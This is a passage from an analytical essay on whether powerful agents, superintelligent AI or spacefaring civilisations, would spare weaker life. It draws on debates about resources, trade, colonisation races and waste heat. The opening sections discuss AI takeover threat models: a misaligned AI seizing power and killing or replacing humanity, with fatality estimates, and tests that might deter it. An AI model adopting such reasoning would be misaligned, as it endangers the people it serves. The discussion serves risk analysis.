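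If such an agent spared Earth, the delay would matter more to it than the lost sunlight. In a reply to Soares, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow a very rapid industrial expansion by something like a month, and that killing humanity would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. He also thought that pollution from the expansion was a more plausible cause of human death than a Dyson sphere.

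Soares gives a second reason for an indifferent AI to kill people, which is that humans who had built one superintelligence might build another. He thinks destroying them would be easier than monitoring them forever. Carl Shulman, who largely agreed with Christiano, answered that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using a trivial share of its resources. Extraterrestrials who could cross interstellar space would have even less to fear from us, at least for a while.

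### How much concern would be enough

Christiano doubts that an agent would be completely indifferent, though he doesn't deny that such indifference would be deadly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he notes that people willingly give up far more than that to preserve the environment, to help beings they mostly don't care about, or even to treat fictional characters well. He expects most minds to have messy preferences with many parts, so there are many chances for one of them to include some concern for others.

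In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another post by Soares, Christiano added that humans care a little about what cows themselves want, even though cows have no power over us. Others saw problems with relying on this sort of concern. One loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. Another thought that a mind might, after long reflection, prefer to benefit the best beings it could create over those that already existed. A third asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its concern to protecting the weak might not also devote a trillionth to watching its enemies suffer.

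Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he worries that it would replace us with an improved imitation. Christiano replies that if you try to help some creatures and they hate what you propose, you would normally try something else. But we don't know how many alien or artificial minds would be considerate in this way.

Even the right kind of concern may be too weak to protect humans. Suppose an agent values all stars equally and each living human as much as one star. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and its eight billion people are worth eight billion stars to the agent, so it lets that sunlight reach Earth. Now suppose that sparing Earth would delay the agent's probes just long enough to lose one galaxy of a hundred billion stars. The agent would then destroy Earth. It would spare Earth only if it valued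 each person at more than 12.5 stars.

That galaxy might be only a billionth of everything the agent could reach. If each additional galaxy matters less to the agent than the last, the billionth may be worth almost nothing to it, and a slight concern for humans would be enough to save them. If it values every galaxy as much as the first, the small fraction doesn't make it more likely to spare them. People who argue that the agent would give up little by sparing Earth therefore have to make assumptions about its other goals as well as its kindness.

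Ryan Greenblatt estimates the probabilities of these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which imagines that AI systems with goals their developers never intended have seized practically all power. He guesses an 85 percent chance that the systems would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from concern or from outside incentives. He also guesses about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the systems were impatient, were racing one another, or never acted on such a minor priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and works.

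After some adjustments, Greenblatt estimates a 15 percent chance that industrial expansion would cause human extinction. Adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AI systems that actively want to kill people, he gets a 25 percent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. A commenter put the chance that the AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Replacing the 85 percent in Greenblatt's multiplication with 15 percent lowers the result from 70 percent to 12 percent, so most of this disagreement is about whether the systems would care at all.

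Each side's argument relies on assumptions that don't follow from intelligence alone. Yudkowsky and Soares must assume that the agent has no concern for existing beings, or too little to outweigh the gain, and that nobody else gives it a reason to hold back. Christiano and Greenblatt must assume that the agent cares about those beings enough to accept the delay, and that it acts on that concern.

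An AI would have to care more to keep other species alive than to keep humans alive, because humans could survive the destruction of the biosphere. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans, destroy the biosphere and keep the people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run the minds on computers, perhaps using a trillionth of its resources.

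### Trade, curiosity and fear of being watched

A selfish agent might spare weaker life because it gained something by doing so. Trade is the most familiar possibility. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each concentrates on what it does relatively well and trades for the rest.

Yudkowsky objects that the principle compares trade only with having no dealings at all, when a much stronger party could also seize the weaker party's resources. Suppose visitors could use Earth's share of the sunlight to make goods worth 100, while humans could use it to make goods worth only 1 to the visitors. Trading with the humans would bring the visitors at most 1, which is better than ignoring them, but seizing the planet would bring 100 minus the cost of the seizure. Trade therefore protects the humans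 only if seizing the planet would cost the visitors more than 99.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics argue that a stronger mind could lose a lot by trying to kill people, because people fight hard against anyone who tries to kill them and a society of many agents may have laws against predation. These deterrents give little protection to beings that cannot resist. Soares gives the example of horses, whose population fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like having them around.

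Curiosity might also protect us. A living planet contains information that a lifeless one doesn't, and Shulman lists science among the practical reasons to keep humans alive. But a curious mind might be satisfied with samples and recordings. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, which most people wouldn't consider the survival they hope for. Curiosity protects a living world best if the stronger mind wants to observe how that world continues to develop.

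A cautious agent might worry about how others would judge its treatment of weaker beings. An older civilisation could be watching, or a potential partner might one day ask about it. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, gives unfriendly machines practical reasons not to exterminate humanity. More exotic versions of the argument suggest that an AI could never be sure that its world was not a simulation designed to test it. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, defends an argument of this type, which he traces to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson and which Soares rejects.

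This argument is much stronger because the agent would give up so little by sparing Earth. *Alignment by default* points out that even a small chance of being in a simulation might be enough. Suppose the agent would lose everything if a watcher caught it destroying Earth, but would give up only the 4.5 parts in ten billion of sunlight by sparing it. The agent should then spare Earth if it thinks the chance that such a watcher exists is greater than about one in two billion.

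But a watcher might instead be testing how fast the agent can expand, and punish any hesitation. If *p* is the probability of a watcher that punishes destruction and *q* is the probability of one that punishes restraint, the agent should spare Earth only when *p* − *q* is greater than the fraction it gives up. A difference of one in two billion is tiny, but it could be positive or negative. We might be able to say more if the watchers were real extraterrestrials. An older civilisation would have reason to dislike a neighbour that destroys inhabited planets, because its own could be next.

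### Selfish and universalist aliens

Baum and colleagues ask what ethics extraterrestrials might have. They call a civilisation selfish if it intrinsically values only itself, including its own lives and welfare. A universalist civilisation values the same thing equally wherever it occurs. If it values happiness, for instance, it counts human happiness as much as its own.

Some of the selfish motives that popular stories give aliens are unconvincing. Baum and colleagues observe that molecules from Earth might be useless to aliens as food, and that a species capable of interstellar travel has probably met its needs for food and labour in other ways. They think selfish aliens would be more likely to want to spread their beliefs, as human missionaries have done, or use humans to expand their economy. Being drawn into an alien economy could be good or bad for us, depending on the aliens' methods.

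Baum and colleagues argue that universalism seems so much more peaceful partly because humans are alike. Fighting makes nearly all humans less happy, so someone who wants to maximise human happiness will usually avoid it. This may not hold between species that differ greatly in how efficiently they turn resources into whatever the universalist values.

Suppose a universalist civilisation wants as many lives as possible and can support each one on 100 watts. With all the sunlight that reaches Earth, it could support about 200,000 times the present human population, so it would see a moral reason to replace us. A selfish civilisation with plenty of energy at home might not bother with Earth.

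Aliens might also harm humanity to protect others. Baum and colleagues describe a civilisation that values the number or diversity of civilisations. It would ordinarily want ours to survive, but it might see how humans have treated other species and conclude that we would treat other civilisations the same way. If it thought we could not change, it might strike first. A few people who place intrinsic value on ecosystems have argued that it would be better if humanity were much smaller or did not exist, which is a faint human precedent for this reasoning. Baum and colleagues suggest leaving evidence of our environmental damage out of messages we send into space, but advise against denying the damage, in case the recipients already know.

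Baum and colleagues also see some reason to expect cooperation, because sustainable human populations on Earth tend to protect their ecosystems. But they distinguish conservationists, who protect an ecosystem for their own benefit, from preservationists, who protect it for its own sake. An alien conservationist would look after its own planet but might be willing to strip ours.

### The zoo hypothesis

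The zoo hypothesis describes a kind of restraint that would be hard for us to notice. It holds that extraterrestrials are widespread but hide from us and treat Earth as a wildlife preserve. Baum and colleagues mention that the extraterrestrials might be waiting for humans to reach some milestone, such as faster travel, international unity or a sustainable society. Until then they could observe us from among the asteroids. A very advanced civilisation might surround Earth with a kind of planetarium that makes the universe look empty to us.

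We could test the simplest version of the zoo hypothesis by searching the asteroid belt for mining, probes or unexplained heat. No such search could rule out the planetarium version, because it predicts the same observations as a universe with no aliens. The hypothesis also requires that every civilisation able to reach Earth respect the preserve, or that one of them be strong enough to stop the others. It describes how powerful beings might leave us alone, but an empty sky is no particular reason to think that they do.

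Its name also comes from human practice. People keep animals in zoos and set aside land for wildlife, so we can see how one intelligent species treats life that cannot bargain with it.

### How humans treat other species

Prehistoric hunters had already reduced the numbers of many large animals, but the record since 1850 is detailed enough to compare with changes in wealth and law. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates the total weight of the world's mammals. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domestic mammals together. Humans and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where several of the researchers work, estimates that wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, 70 percent less than in the 1850s.

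Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) reports that livestock and pets make up 59 percent of the weight of all mammals, humans 36 percent and wild mammals 5 percent. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. The estimate for wild mammals could be off by a few percentage points, but their share would still be far below 10 percent.

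Biomass measures how much room animals have, but it is a poor measure of how well they live. There are far more cattle than there would be without humans, because a stronger species profits from breeding them for food. Soares expects even this protection to weaken if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, and it may not count as protection at all, given the conditions on factory farms.

In most recorded cases, humans have also taken most of a species' space or most of its animals without driving it extinct. Marine mammals lost about 70 percent of their biomass after the 1850s, according to Greenspoon and colleagues, but only about 2 percent of marine mammal species are recorded as extinct. *Circling the drain* counts just under 700 vertebrate species recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over the past 520 years. Many more extinctions have probably gone unrecorded, especially among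 small invertebrates.

Protected areas seem to help mammals survive. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compares the medium and large mammals at 73 sites in a large dry forest region of South America with estimates of those that once lived there. The average weight of these mammals at a site fell from about 390 to 90 kilograms. The sites with the most remaining mammals coincided with existing protected areas. This may be partly because governments put reserves where wildlife had already survived, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the protection helped.

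The change in behaviour is easier to date with whales. Nautilus' *Humans have upended the world's balance of mammals* attributes the decline of marine mammals to industrial whaling and heavy hunting in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. An international moratorium took effect in 1986, and most commercial whaling ended, though a few countries have continued to hunt. The biomass of marine mammals has risen moderately in recent decades.

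This record fits Christiano's view fairly well. Humans give up far more than a billionth of their resources for other species, and an agent that treated us as we now treat whales would leave Earth its sunlight. The record also supports some of Soares's pessimism, since humans took nearly everything they found useful before they showed much restraint. Humans also have selfish reasons for restraint that a visitor from space would lack, because we depend on the same air and ecosystems as other animals.

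Concern for whales is unlikely to have grown because people became more intelligent. Human brains hardly changed between the 1850s and the 1980s, yet in that time people first hunted whales on an industrial scale and then largely stopped. Their knowledge and technology did grow, but this made it easier both to hunt whales and to stop. Engineers developed factory ships that could process whales at sea, and chemists found substitutes for whale oil.

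Greater wealth may have made restraint easier. By 1986, petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced most uses of whale oil, and there were fewer whales left to catch, so ending whaling meant giving up relatively little. But as the world grew richer, people bought more meat, and the Weizmann Institute reports that the biomass of domestic animals has grown by 400 percent since 1850. Wealth seems to help animals when it gives people a cheap alternative to using them, but harm them when it lets people buy more animal products.

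Moral change probably mattered too, though in the case of whaling we can't separate its effect from the fact that restraint was becoming easier. *Niceness is unnatural* offers one explanation of human concern for others. People can often tell who really cares about them and who only wants a deal, so those who care sincerely do better in human society. That would explain concern for friends and partners. Concern for whales would be a by-product, since a whale can't reward anyone for caring about it. Extraterrestrials who evolved in similar groups might also come to care about other species, but we would have no reason to expect this of a species that lived alone.

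The outcome also depends on who decides. A comment under *On eating the sun* predicts that even a loosely democratic humanity would not dismantle the Sun, because most people would want to go on living on Earth. Unlike those people, the inhabitants of a planet that an alien civilisation wanted to use would have no vote. Whales have no vote either, but they got a moratorium on whaling because enough people campaigned for them.

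## Whether competition favours those who take the most

Even if most of the powerful civilisations left inhabited planets alone, the rest could still endanger weaker life. If restrained civilisations stay at home while a few others spread from star to star, those few will eventually hold most of the territory. This selection argument requires only a few greedy founders, descendants who behave like them, and enough space and time for the difference to add up.

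In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson turned the argument into a mathematical model. He thought that astronomers who wrote about aliens relied too much on their intuitions about society, and that economic theory would at least show which conclusions followed from which assumptions.

### A race between the stars

Hanson treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars, each of which is kept by whoever arrives first. A seed, meaning any craft that can start a colony, lands at an unclaimed oasis and uses the local matter and energy to build equipment. The resulting colony then launches its own seeds. Dust and breakdowns destroy many of these on the way, but each survivor can start another colony.

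The colonists decide how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, and how fast and how far to send them. Some of these choices spread a family of colonies outward faster than others, and the faster families take fresh oases before the slower ones arrive. After enough generations, everyone at the frontier descends from colonists who chose something close to the fastest possible strategy. They put no resources into comfort or conservation that could have gone into speed, because the families that did so have fallen behind.

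The condition for staying at the frontier can be written with four quantities. Let *x* be the distance from one colony to the next, and *T* the time from the landing of a seed to the landing of its offspring. Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches, and *A* the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. A colony then leaves *G* = *N*/*A* successors on average, and frontier colonists

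maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1.

Colonists at the frontier cover as much distance per year as they can without dying out. Hanson shows that at a stable frontier *G*, the average number of successors each colony leaves, is exactly 1. If colonies there regularly left two, some family could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, still maintain its numbers, and get ahead of the others.

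For example, suppose that seeds travel at half the speed of light and that only one in ten survives each 10 light-years of travel, so one in a hundred survives 20 light-years and one in a thousand survives 30. Suppose also that a colony grows quickly at first and slows as it uses up the best material.

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance one seed survives (light-years) | Years per generation | Light-years per century |
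|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 14.3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 30 | 160 | 18.75 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 40 | 280 | 14.3 |

The best of these choices is to stay for a century and send 1,000 seeds 30 light-years. If the colony sent them only 20 light-years, ten would survive instead of one, but the family would advance at just 14.3 light-years per century and fall behind.

Suppose another group spends nine-tenths of its output on living well. After a century it can launch only 100 seeds, enough for one to survive a 20-light-year trip, so it advances at 14.3 light-years per century. After 100,000 years, the group that spends everything on seeds has travelled 18,750 light-years, and the comfortable group is more than 4,000 light-years behind. Other people already own every good oasis the comfortable group reaches, even though nobody has attacked it.

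Such heavy losses also make sturdy seeds valuable. If a colony could double the distance over which a tenth of its seeds survive, it would need only about 32 seeds, instead of 1,000, to get one across 30 light-years. It would therefore be worth using up to 32 times as many resources on each seed. The effect is larger on longer journeys. Hanson calculates that a million seeds can be worth as much as a trillion that travel half as far.

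Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Frontier colonists ignore anything that takes too long to yield growth, which might include most of a star's light. They are destructive, but they don't really hoard, since they use resources up quickly and move on. A living planet in their path would be in danger if it offered faster growth than the nearby asteroids, but otherwise might escape.

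### What the race depends on

Hanson's conclusion needs several premises besides the limit on travel speed:

- Colonists' values vary, or can change, and descendants usually inherit them.
- Colonies are independent enough to act on their own values.
- Expansion continues for enough generations to separate the fast families from the slow ones.
- Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases.

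None of these premises is that intelligent beings tend to be greedy. Plants meet most of them, and a plant that scatters thousands of seeds also leaves one successor on average. Intelligence is presumably necessary for building starships, and it lets colonists calculate the fastest strategy instead of finding it by chance, but the race selects for greed only because its rules reward greed.

The premise about property concerns institutions. Unclaimed stars are an open-access resource, like a fishery without quotas. If an authority could assign each oasis to a particular family in advance, or make every colony leave half of its oasis untouched, arriving first would bring much less advantage, and families that spent everything on speed would have less reason to expect to take over. To this extent the model supports the incentives view, because the destruction in it results from a missing rule.

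But Hanson has a physical reason for leaving the rule out. He thinks it would be especially hard to enforce property rights against seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If he is right, any civilisation that spreads far enough will face the same incentives to race for resources, even if it had abolished private property on its own planet. Destruction would then be a normal result of interstellar expansion, even though it didn't follow from intelligence.

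### Whether colonists could agree to hold back

Hanson returned to the problem of enforcement in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter about human descendants a million years from now. He imagines a strong central government that keeps all colonists' personalities nearly the same throughout that time, with every colonist working to prevent deviation. If they all wanted colonisation to be slow, it would be slow, because there would be no faster colonists for selection to favour.

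Such a government would have to act during what Hanson calls a crucial era, which begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who leaves without permission, but pursuit gets harder once progress slows.

Suppose that rebels leave at half the speed of light, and that the authorities take a century to build ships that travel at 0.6 times the speed of light. The pursuers catch up after flying for 500 years, 300 light-years from home. If both sides' ships already have the same top speed, the pursuers never catch up. The authorities can threaten colonists who stay behind, but threats and rewards from home will no longer have much influence on the frontier.

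Hanson estimates at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants at that date, and he doesn't present the race as inevitable.

Hanson also concedes that most of the volume colonists have passed through will eventually lie far behind the frontier, where the race is over. A family of colonists can stay competitive for a long time while leaving a tiny fraction of its resources with people who stop and settle. Hanson assumes that settled colonies can defend themselves against invaders from other stars with few resources, so the first people to stay could keep their oasis indefinitely and then populate the deserted ones nearby. Selection acts only weakly on what these people want, so the model can't predict whether they would build gardens or strip every asteroid.

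### The argument that only the peaceful survive

Sagan's idea that reckless civilisations soon destroy themselves suggests that selection works against those who take the most. In a passage from 1983 that Hanson quotes, Sagan and the astronomer William Newman argue that in the civilisations that survive, practically every state and individual must have learned mutual respect. On this argument, the only societies that last long enough to settle much of the galaxy are the ones least likely to build empires there.

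The astronomer Michael Papagiannis based a similar argument on resources. In *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations* (1988), he considered it unrealistic to transport resources between stars, so a civilisation that lasts for millions of years would have to keep its use of matter and energy practically constant. In 1984 he had predicted that natural selection would fill the galaxy with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

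Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, add that colonisation can't make room for a population that keeps growing at a steady rate. At 2 percent a year, a population becomes about 400 million times larger in a thousand years. In that time, even ships travelling at the speed of light could reach only the stars within 1,000 light-years, perhaps ten or twenty million of them. Each would have to support at least 20 times the original population. Growth at a fixed percentage eventually outpaces expansion at a fixed speed, so every civilisation has to slow its population growth at some point.

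Slower population growth also makes colonisation much slower in their model. A wave of colonists from the nearest independent civilisation takes about 30 million years to reach Earth if each settled planet fills up, but about 13 billion years if the population doesn't grow. They suggest that beings who no longer aged might be especially reluctant to leave home, because they could lose millions of years of life in a spaceship accident.

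The arithmetic is correct, but it limits how fast a population can grow, not how much each member uses. Each colony at Hanson's frontier leaves only one successor on average, yet still consumes everything that helps it move faster. The caution of immortals doesn't weaken the selection argument much either, because even if cautious people came to dominate the home planet, everyone elsewhere would descend from those who left.

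In *The Great Filter*, a paper on why we see no signs of other civilisations, Hanson (1998) objects that peacefulness would have to arise very reliably, and that Sagan, Newman and Papagiannis give no reason to expect this. If 999 of every 1,000 surviving civilisations settled only their own star and the remaining one settled a million, that one would hold more than 99.9 percent of settled stars. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) calls this kind of mistake the "monocultural fallacy" and finds it in many arguments that sustainability would keep civilisations from filling the galaxy.

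Hanson also separates a tendency to colonise from a tendency to fight. Temporarily powerful groups may show more of both, but he knows of no other correlation between them. A nuclear war could therefore remove the warlike and leave plenty of peaceful colonists. Even if a catastrophe did remove the colonisers, he expects selection to bring back the tendency to colonise as long as people are free to differ. He cites imperial China to show how hard it is to hold everyone back, since it closed itself to exploration for a time while competitors in Europe carried on.

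Sagan and Newman's argument is strongest before a civilisation leaves its planet, when one group's recklessness can kill everyone, including any would-be colonisers. Hanson accepts that a war could do this, but thinks it would probably have to happen before people spread across their own solar system. After that, a reckless colony may destroy itself without stopping the others.

### Competing without giving up other aims

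Carl Shulman accepts that a race might happen but doubts that it would favour beings who care only about expansion. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to spread at the same time. One wants only to expand, and the other wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The second can send out probes at nearly the maximum speed and wait until they have claimed everything within reach before using the resources to create happy lives.

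A probe meant to do more than expand only needs to carry an additional set of instructions. Self-copying probes already need an enormous store of information about navigation and manufacturing, and Shulman suggests that instructions for later might increase this by about one part in a billion. Because information is only part of a probe's mass, the delay might be one part in a trillion. At that rate, the probe would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind pure expanders over ten billion light-years, much less than the random differences caused by meteorites and the spacing of stars.

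The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the competition for space can't go on forever. If space were endless and accessible, even so small a handicap would eventually be decisive. Shulman also expects the instructions to survive the journey, because computers can compare copies and correct errors far more reliably than living cells can. This weakens Hanson's premise that values will change along the way.

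Shulman's argument is about what happens to the universe after the race, and it gives no reason to think that anyone in the way would be safe. He expects the well-meaning civilisation to burn resources for speed too, as long as this increases the total it can eventually use well. The inhabitants of a planet that its probes dismantled in the first year would not benefit from the happy lives that came later.

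Avoiding inhabited planets may barely slow colonists, though. Suppose that the colonists in the earlier example find life at one target in a million, and lose 5 light-years each time they choose another star instead. Over a million journeys of 30 light-years each, they would lose 5 light-years out of 30 million, or one part in six million. That handicap is much larger than Shulman's, but it is still small, and it disappears if an equally good star is nearby. Competition would therefore put little pressure on colonists to destroy life, if life is rare and they want to spare it. If living planets were common, or were the best places to stop, avoiding them would slow the colonists much more.

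### A few long jumps

Hanson's selection effect also needs many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that an advanced civilisation could settle almost everything within reach in two or three generations of self-copying machines. Launchers powered by the Sun could send machines of about 30 grams directly to every reachable galaxy, using at most about six hours of the Sun's output. On arrival, each machine would build more and send them to nearly every star in its galaxy.

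In the earlier example, colonists who move 30 light-years at a time need more than 3,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. If one type of colonist leaves 1 percent more descendants per generation than another, its advantage over that many generations grows to more than a hundred trillion to one. Over two generations, the advantage is about 2 percent. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the long-jump method produces no tendency to waste resources, and that a civilisation could more easily control the whole project from the centre.

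This makes the founders' values much more important. Whether the founders want to preserve living planets or strip them, their machines will probably still be doing that at the end, because selection is unlikely to change the goal.

The 2013 plan shows that long jumps are possible, but it isn't designed to win a race. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) describes two groups from the same civilisation competing to reach distant places first. The group with more resources generally wins. In one example, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources reaches a destination 200 light-years away in 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years to get there directly, but it can arrive in 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars and uses them to launch faster ships.

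So taking more at the start can bring victory later, even with very few generations. But this advantage is limited because dust and radiation become more dangerous at high speeds, and once ships are travelling as fast as they can survive, more fuel is of little use. Sandberg finds that the resources needed for speed are very small compared with those in the space the ships can reach. The main exception is a contest in which both sides have reached this maximum speed and keep sending more ships, each hoping that one of its own will get through first, which could use up almost any amount of resources.

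Sandberg therefore doubts that fast expansion has to be wasteful, but he doesn't think civilisations can safely leave the outcome to chance. Nobody can enforce an agreement after the parties have lost contact, so they would have to set good ground rules before they leave.

### A single authority

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines how humanity might avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Its historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even if they were as intelligent and as greedy as the farmers.

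Assadi considers three conditions that might prevent such an outcome. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but do long-term harm. Independent states could agree to do the same, as users of shared fisheries sometimes do without a central authority. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors. Easy defence would protect territory that people already hold, but it wouldn't stop a race for unclaimed stars or protect life too weak to defend itself.

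According to Hanson, a government that wanted to escape selection altogether would have to regulate births, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas. It would also have to be fairly undemocratic, because otherwise the groups that grew fastest could vote to change the rules. A government that only wanted to protect inhabited planets might need much less control, but it would still have to prevent anyone from leaving to live by other rules.

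Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a civilisation with no use for distant galaxies might still expand, sending "police probes" to most of them so that no group could escape and settle there first. It might also send probes to keep other civilisations from gaining resources they could use against it, and those civilisations could regard this as an attack. The probes might sit idle for billions of years without harming any ecosystem, but an observer who saw them arrive would have trouble telling them from the first wave of an invasion.

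Even a very durable government might not last long enough. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a million years of such rule would be a tiny part of the time that Earth has left. Competition could start again among the government's successors, or when it met a civilisation from another planet. Assadi also warns that attempts to stop competition from eroding human values may carry serious risks of their own. One such risk is to weaker life. Among many competing civilisations, some may want to protect inhabited planets and be strong enough to do it, but if a single authority decided to use those planets, nobody would be left to stop it.

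## Whether any energy-hungry civilisation damages its planet

A civilisation with no rivals and no wish to conquer anybody would still need energy, and using it would affect its surroundings. Some researchers therefore defend a physical version of the intelligence view, arguing that a technological species changes its planet because of how much energy it uses, whatever its goals or economic system. *Searching for Technosignatures* (2019), for example, suggests that heating from energy use "could be a universal feature" of planets where a technological civilisation has grown large.

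The argument combines a claim about physics with a claim about behaviour. We can calculate from physics how a given amount of energy use affects a planet, but whether a civilisation ever uses enough to do serious harm depends on how long it keeps growing.

### Growth at 1 percent a year

The best-known assumption about growth comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who tried in 1964 to estimate how powerful a transmitter another civilisation could build. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the power they use. His original Type I civilisation uses about 4 terawatts (4 trillion watts), close to what humans used at the time. A Type II civilisation uses all the power of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a Type III the power of a whole galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Later writers usually define Type I as using all the power available to a planet, which humans are still far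 from doing.

Kardashev assumed that energy use would grow by 1 percent a year. If a civilisation starts with power *P*₀ and grows by a fraction *a* each year, the number of years it takes to reach power *P* is

*t* = ln(*P*/*P*₀) / ln(1 + *a*).

At 1 percent annual growth, energy use would take about 3,200 years to rise from 4 terawatts to the output of the Sun, a factor of 10¹⁴. Kardashev gave the same figure, and calculated that human energy use would equal the output of 100 billion suns after 5,800 years. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) quotes him as seeing "no reasons why the tempo of increase in energy consumption should fall" substantially.

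Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in a later paper also called *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, report that annual growth in energy use has slowed to around 2 percent, from the 7 percent that the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner used in 1975 based on the data available then. Energy use doubles every ten years at 7 percent and every 35 years at 2 percent. If the rate can change this much in half a century, we have little reason to expect any particular rate to last for thousands of years.

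### Waste heat

Energy that people take from fuel ends up as heat, even when it does useful work first. A car's engine warms the air directly, and the energy that moves the car turns into heat in the brakes, the tyres and the air around it. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko pointed out in 1969 that if energy use kept growing at the rate of the time, in less than two hundred years it would produce heat comparable to the energy Earth receives from the Sun.

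We can redo this sum with Kardashev's slower growth. Humans now use about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. At 1 percent a year, human power use would match the absorbed sunlight after

ln(6,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 870 years.

Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero, so Earth's average temperature would have to rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, from 288 to about 342 kelvin. This is a warming of about 54 degrees Celsius.

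Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, did a more careful version of this calculation, using two levels of warming that would make a planet less habitable. The lower one is 6 degrees, at which some ecological models predict a global collapse of biodiversity if the warming is fast. The higher one is about 42 degrees, which could produce a "moist greenhouse", a state in which so much water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere that the planet gradually loses its oceans to space. If *Q* is the waste heat, *F* is the absorbed sunlight and *T*₀ is the original temperature, the warming in their model is

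Δ*T* = *T*₀[(1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4) − 1].

Starting from today's 20 terawatts, this formula gives the following results.

| Warming from waste heat | Power use (terawatts) | Years from now at 1% growth | Years from now at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 10,000 | 630 | 320 |
| 42°C | 87,000 | 840 | 420 |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that an Earth-like planet would probably become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of a civilisation's exponential growth in energy use, at a growth rate of around 1 percent a year. If engineers built more efficient machines that cut the waste heat to a tenth, growth at 1 percent would cancel the improvement in only about 230 years.

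Solar power adds less heat, because the energy was already reaching the planet. But solar panels can warm a planet if they are darker than the ground beneath them, since they absorb light that the ground would have reflected into space. Earth reflects about 30 percent of its sunlight, so in Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black panels would add about 0.3 terawatts of heat for every terawatt they collected. Covering the entire planet with such panels would warm it by about 27 degrees and leave plants without light. A civilisation that wanted more power would have to bring in extra sunlight from space, which would heat the planet further.

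Waste heat limits growth in energy use under socialism and capitalism alike, but the danger comes from the growth. By the same formula, a civilisation that used 20 terawatts forever would warm its planet by only about an eightieth of a degree, and one that used 100 times as much would warm it by about 1.2 degrees. Humans now produce about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre of Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases they have added trap about 2.7. So human energy use has warmed Earth mostly because of the fuels people burn, and other energy sources would have avoided nearly all of this warming.

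A civilisation approaching the limit could stop growing, or it could move its industry elsewhere. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis suggest that waste heat might drive a civilisation to spread out, perhaps by turning an uninhabited planet like Mercury into an industrial "service world". This would protect the civilisation's own ecosystems and, if the other planet were lifeless, do no ecological damage there. But expanding could also let the civilisation go on acquiring resources for much longer, and it might eventually want an inhabited planet.

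A large effect on a planet is also not necessarily harmful. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (Frank, Alberti and Kleidon, 2017) sorts planets into classes by how much free energy their processes generate, with airless worlds such as the Moon in the lowest class. On Earth, photosynthesis generates a great deal of free energy and keeps the air rich in oxygen, a huge change that animals now depend on. In the highest class, which is so far hypothetical, a technological species strongly influences its planet but acts in ways that its ecosystems can sustain.

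Frank and colleagues object to the Kardashev scale because it encourages people to imagine civilisations using ever more energy while their planets absorb the effects, an attitude they call "planetary brutalism". They also say it isn't yet clear whether any civilisation as energy-intensive as ours can last. Their argument is good evidence that such a species would alter its planet, but it doesn't show whether the species would ruin it.

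### A civilisation that burns its fuel

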